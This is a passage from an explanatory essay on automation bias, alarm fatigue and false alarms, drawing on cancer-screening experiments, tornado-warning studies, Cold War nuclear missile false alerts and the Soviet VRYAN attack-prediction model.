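Telling people about their misses can also shift the balance. In experiments reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), participants who received made-up reports of cancers they had missed later missed fewer but raised more false alarms. When the reports covered both kinds of error, participants raised more false alarms without missing fewer cancers.

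### When people trust the computer too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of one's own judgement. It leads people to accept the aid's false alarms and to overlook dangers that the aid did not flag.

Kunar tested this with students who had learned to recognise cancers in a short training session. Each looked at 1,000 breast X-rays, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box, meant to look like the output of detection software, correctly marked 60 of the cancers. Another 20 cancers had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box. The students missed few cancers when the box was right and many when it was wrong or absent. In earlier experiments that included a condition without any boxes, people missed more cancers when the boxes failed than when they had no help.

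The timing of the prompt mattered too. Kunar compared boxes that appeared with the image and boxes that students could ask to see after giving a first answer:

| Boxes | Cancers missed | False alarms on healthy images |
|---|---|---|
| Shown with the image | 26% | 30% |
| Available on request | 32% | 17% |

The students asked for the boxes only about a third of the time. In a second experiment, they had to judge each image without the boxes, and then always saw the boxes before giving a final answer. They missed fewer cancers than when the boxes appeared immediately, and did not raise more false alarms.

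In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with text, such as "Cancer Present", in four experiments with 152 people. The message appeared on 20 of the 30 images with a cancer and on 90 of the 270 without one, a precision of 18 per cent. People raised more false alarms on images with the message and, on the whole, missed more cancers on images without it. The gap in misses was wider when the computer also labelled the other images, for example as "Cancer Absent", than when it left them unlabelled.

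Even so, the participants flagged about 50 images on average, fewer than half as many as the computer, so they did not accept all its warnings. Their average precision was between 61 and 68 per cent. The experiments did not test people without the computer, so they cannot show whether people would have done better alone. Cancers were also at least ten times as common in the experiments as in real screening.

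This older kind of detection software has had disappointing results in hospitals. Patterson and Kunar cite a large American comparison in which radiologists did no better with it than without it. More recent work has used AI as a separate second reader, with another person deciding when the AI and the first reader disagree. This did at least as well as having two people read every image. A foreign ministry could copy this by asking its analysts to rank countries before they see the model's list. Otherwise the analysts may stop watching the countries the model leaves out, and then nobody would catch its misses.

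### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Alarm fatigue means that people who receive many alarms, most of them false, respond more slowly or stop responding. It is a common worry in hospitals, including the Michigan hospital that paused its sepsis alerts. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to safety engineering, where designers set thresholds very low so that the system misses nothing. Most alarms are then false, and operators lose trust. Researchers call the loss of response the cry-wolf effect.

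If false alarms make officials much less likely to respond, lowering the threshold can mean that they act before fewer crises. Suppose a system catches 60 per cent of crises and officials act on 80 per cent of its alarms, so they act before 48 per cent of crises. With a lower threshold, the system catches 80 per cent of crises, but the extra false alarms lead officials to act on only 50 per cent of alarms. They now act before 40 per cent of crises.

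The best field evidence is mixed. It comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. The paper concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses, or the reverse, because the effects on casualties roughly cancelled out.

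Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Neither study is conclusive, because areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and people do not always report accurately what they did in an emergency.

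An experiment avoids both problems, though with much lower stakes. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both made their decisions worse, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped more, leading people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

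Research on volcanoes gives similar advice. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people stop complying mainly when they read an alert as a prediction that an eruption will happen, so presenting alerts as signs of raised risk may help. The paper notes that missed eruptions destroy trust too. Critics still bring up the failure to warn people before Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia, while later reviewers judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although no major eruption followed.

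Better detection can reduce false alarms too. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, a study of Covid-19 outbreaks in American counties, reports 617 false alarms from its simplest method and 110 from one that combined several sources of data. But the second method also gave fewer correct warnings, so some of the drop in false alarms may have come from raising fewer alarms overall.

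### Nuclear attack warnings

No warning of a nuclear missile attack has ever turned out to be real. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects every attack but gives a false alarm once in a thousand days. In a million days there would be about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones, so an alarm has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real.

A second sensor changes this greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would then give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, which is as rare as an attack. The chance that an attack is under way also depends on how likely one was before the alarm:

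| Chance of an attack that day | One sensor raises an alarm | Both sensors raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (a calm day) | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 (a severe crisis) | 50% | 99.9% |

Real systems raise questions far more often than once in a thousand days. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, counted the conferences that American command posts held between January 1979 and June 1980:

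| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine, for harmless signals or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| To evaluate a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

Possible threats came up about every four days, and people ruled out nearly all of them at the first step. Only four reached senior commanders, about one every 137 days. If the daily risk of a real attack was one in a million, the chance that any one of those four concerned a real attack was about 1 in 7,000.

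The first of the four followed a radar report on 3 October 1979 of a missile launched from a submarine, which was in fact an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, an aide to the president's national security adviser, later called the phone call about it "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). (The Archive is a research group that publishes declassified documents.)

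On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, and according to documents published by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

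On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth 46 cents began to replace zeros with twos in messages about the number of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater explain that staff soon recognised the error because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Three days later, the same fault recurred and the crews returned to their aircraft.

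During one of these alarms, Odom woke his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom phoned again to say that other systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

In the best-known Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

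In all these cases, people corrected a system that raised the alarm too easily. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. But this record contains no real attacks, so it cannot show how often people would dismiss a real one. Someone who ignored every alarm would have been right every time, like the "model" in the first section that always predicts peace. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after staff had recognised the error, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Marshal Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, complained of complacency about false alerts.

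The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that human judgement is a reliable safeguard. As the National Security Archive summarises his argument, officials might have reacted more dangerously if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The probabilities support his argument, because the same alarm is much more likely to be real in a severe crisis, so a commander has better reason to believe it even when it is false.

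People can also add false alarms. During a drill in January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a warning of an incoming missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to retract it (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*).

### The Soviet computer model VRYAN

The Soviet Union also tried to predict a nuclear attack long before any launch. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a computer model that the KGB began using in 1979. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

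VRYAN reportedly combined 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a measure of Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB considered the country safe at 60 and preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, it would have told the political leaders that it could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

The score measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. The KGB linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Since no such attack had happened, the KGB had no cases from which to estimate how much a lower score raised the risk. The most relevant experience was evidence against the assumption, because the United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union. The designers instead chose factors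 they thought had decided the Second World War, in which Germany had invaded the Soviet Union by surprise. As a result, a weak Soviet economy could bring the model closer to an alarm even if American intentions had not changed.

VRYAN's designers made a worst-case assumption where they had no data, which made the model more likely to raise an alarm. People fear the opposite error in machine learning, and a model fitted to decades without an attack would have given a probability close to zero.

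The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack, in a programme usually called RYAN. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that officers sent alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then take the reports as confirmation of its fears. It is unclear how many of these reports were used in the computer model's calculations.

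Even honest reports could have misled Moscow, because a long list of warning signs will almost always contain some that appear by chance. If a list has 200 signs and each appears innocently in one month out of twenty, about ten will appear in a typical peaceful month. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a KGB general's warning to East German colleagues not to be deceived by the large number of indicators. The general wanted the list to include only steps an attacker would have to take, and noted that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness.

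Historians disagree about how much the VRYAN computer model influenced Soviet leaders. The Advisory Board suspected that a computer model would appeal to them because almost all had trained as engineers, which would be a form of automation bias. But the board said its influence was "not clear" and found no sign that military plans depended on it.

Miles is more sceptical in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He describes RYAN as "little more than a fledgling research and development project" in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer. Wolf's note supports this, since the KGB set up a central unit for RYAN only in July 1984 and was still working out its tasks that August. Miles also quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, as saying in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

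The National Security Archive (2018) rejects the view that 1983 was a "non crisis". It published a secret speech from March 1981 in which Andropov told KGB officers that the international situation was more acute than ever before in the Cold War. The speech does not necessarily contradict that view, because Andropov could have considered the situation dangerous without expecting a deliberate attack. Some leaders may also have exaggerated their fears. In a memo from early 1984, also published by the Archive, the CIA's acting director pointed out that Soviet leaders had used international tension before to mobilise their people.

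American analysts may have made the opposite mistake. In 1984 they told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict, and they dismissed statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Advisory Board thought the analysts had explained away inconvenient evidence, and warned that "the safest prediction is always that tomorrow will be like today". It recommended that analysts estimate both the probability of each explanation and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. An explanation that is probably wrong can then still justify precautions, as in the cost-loss rule.
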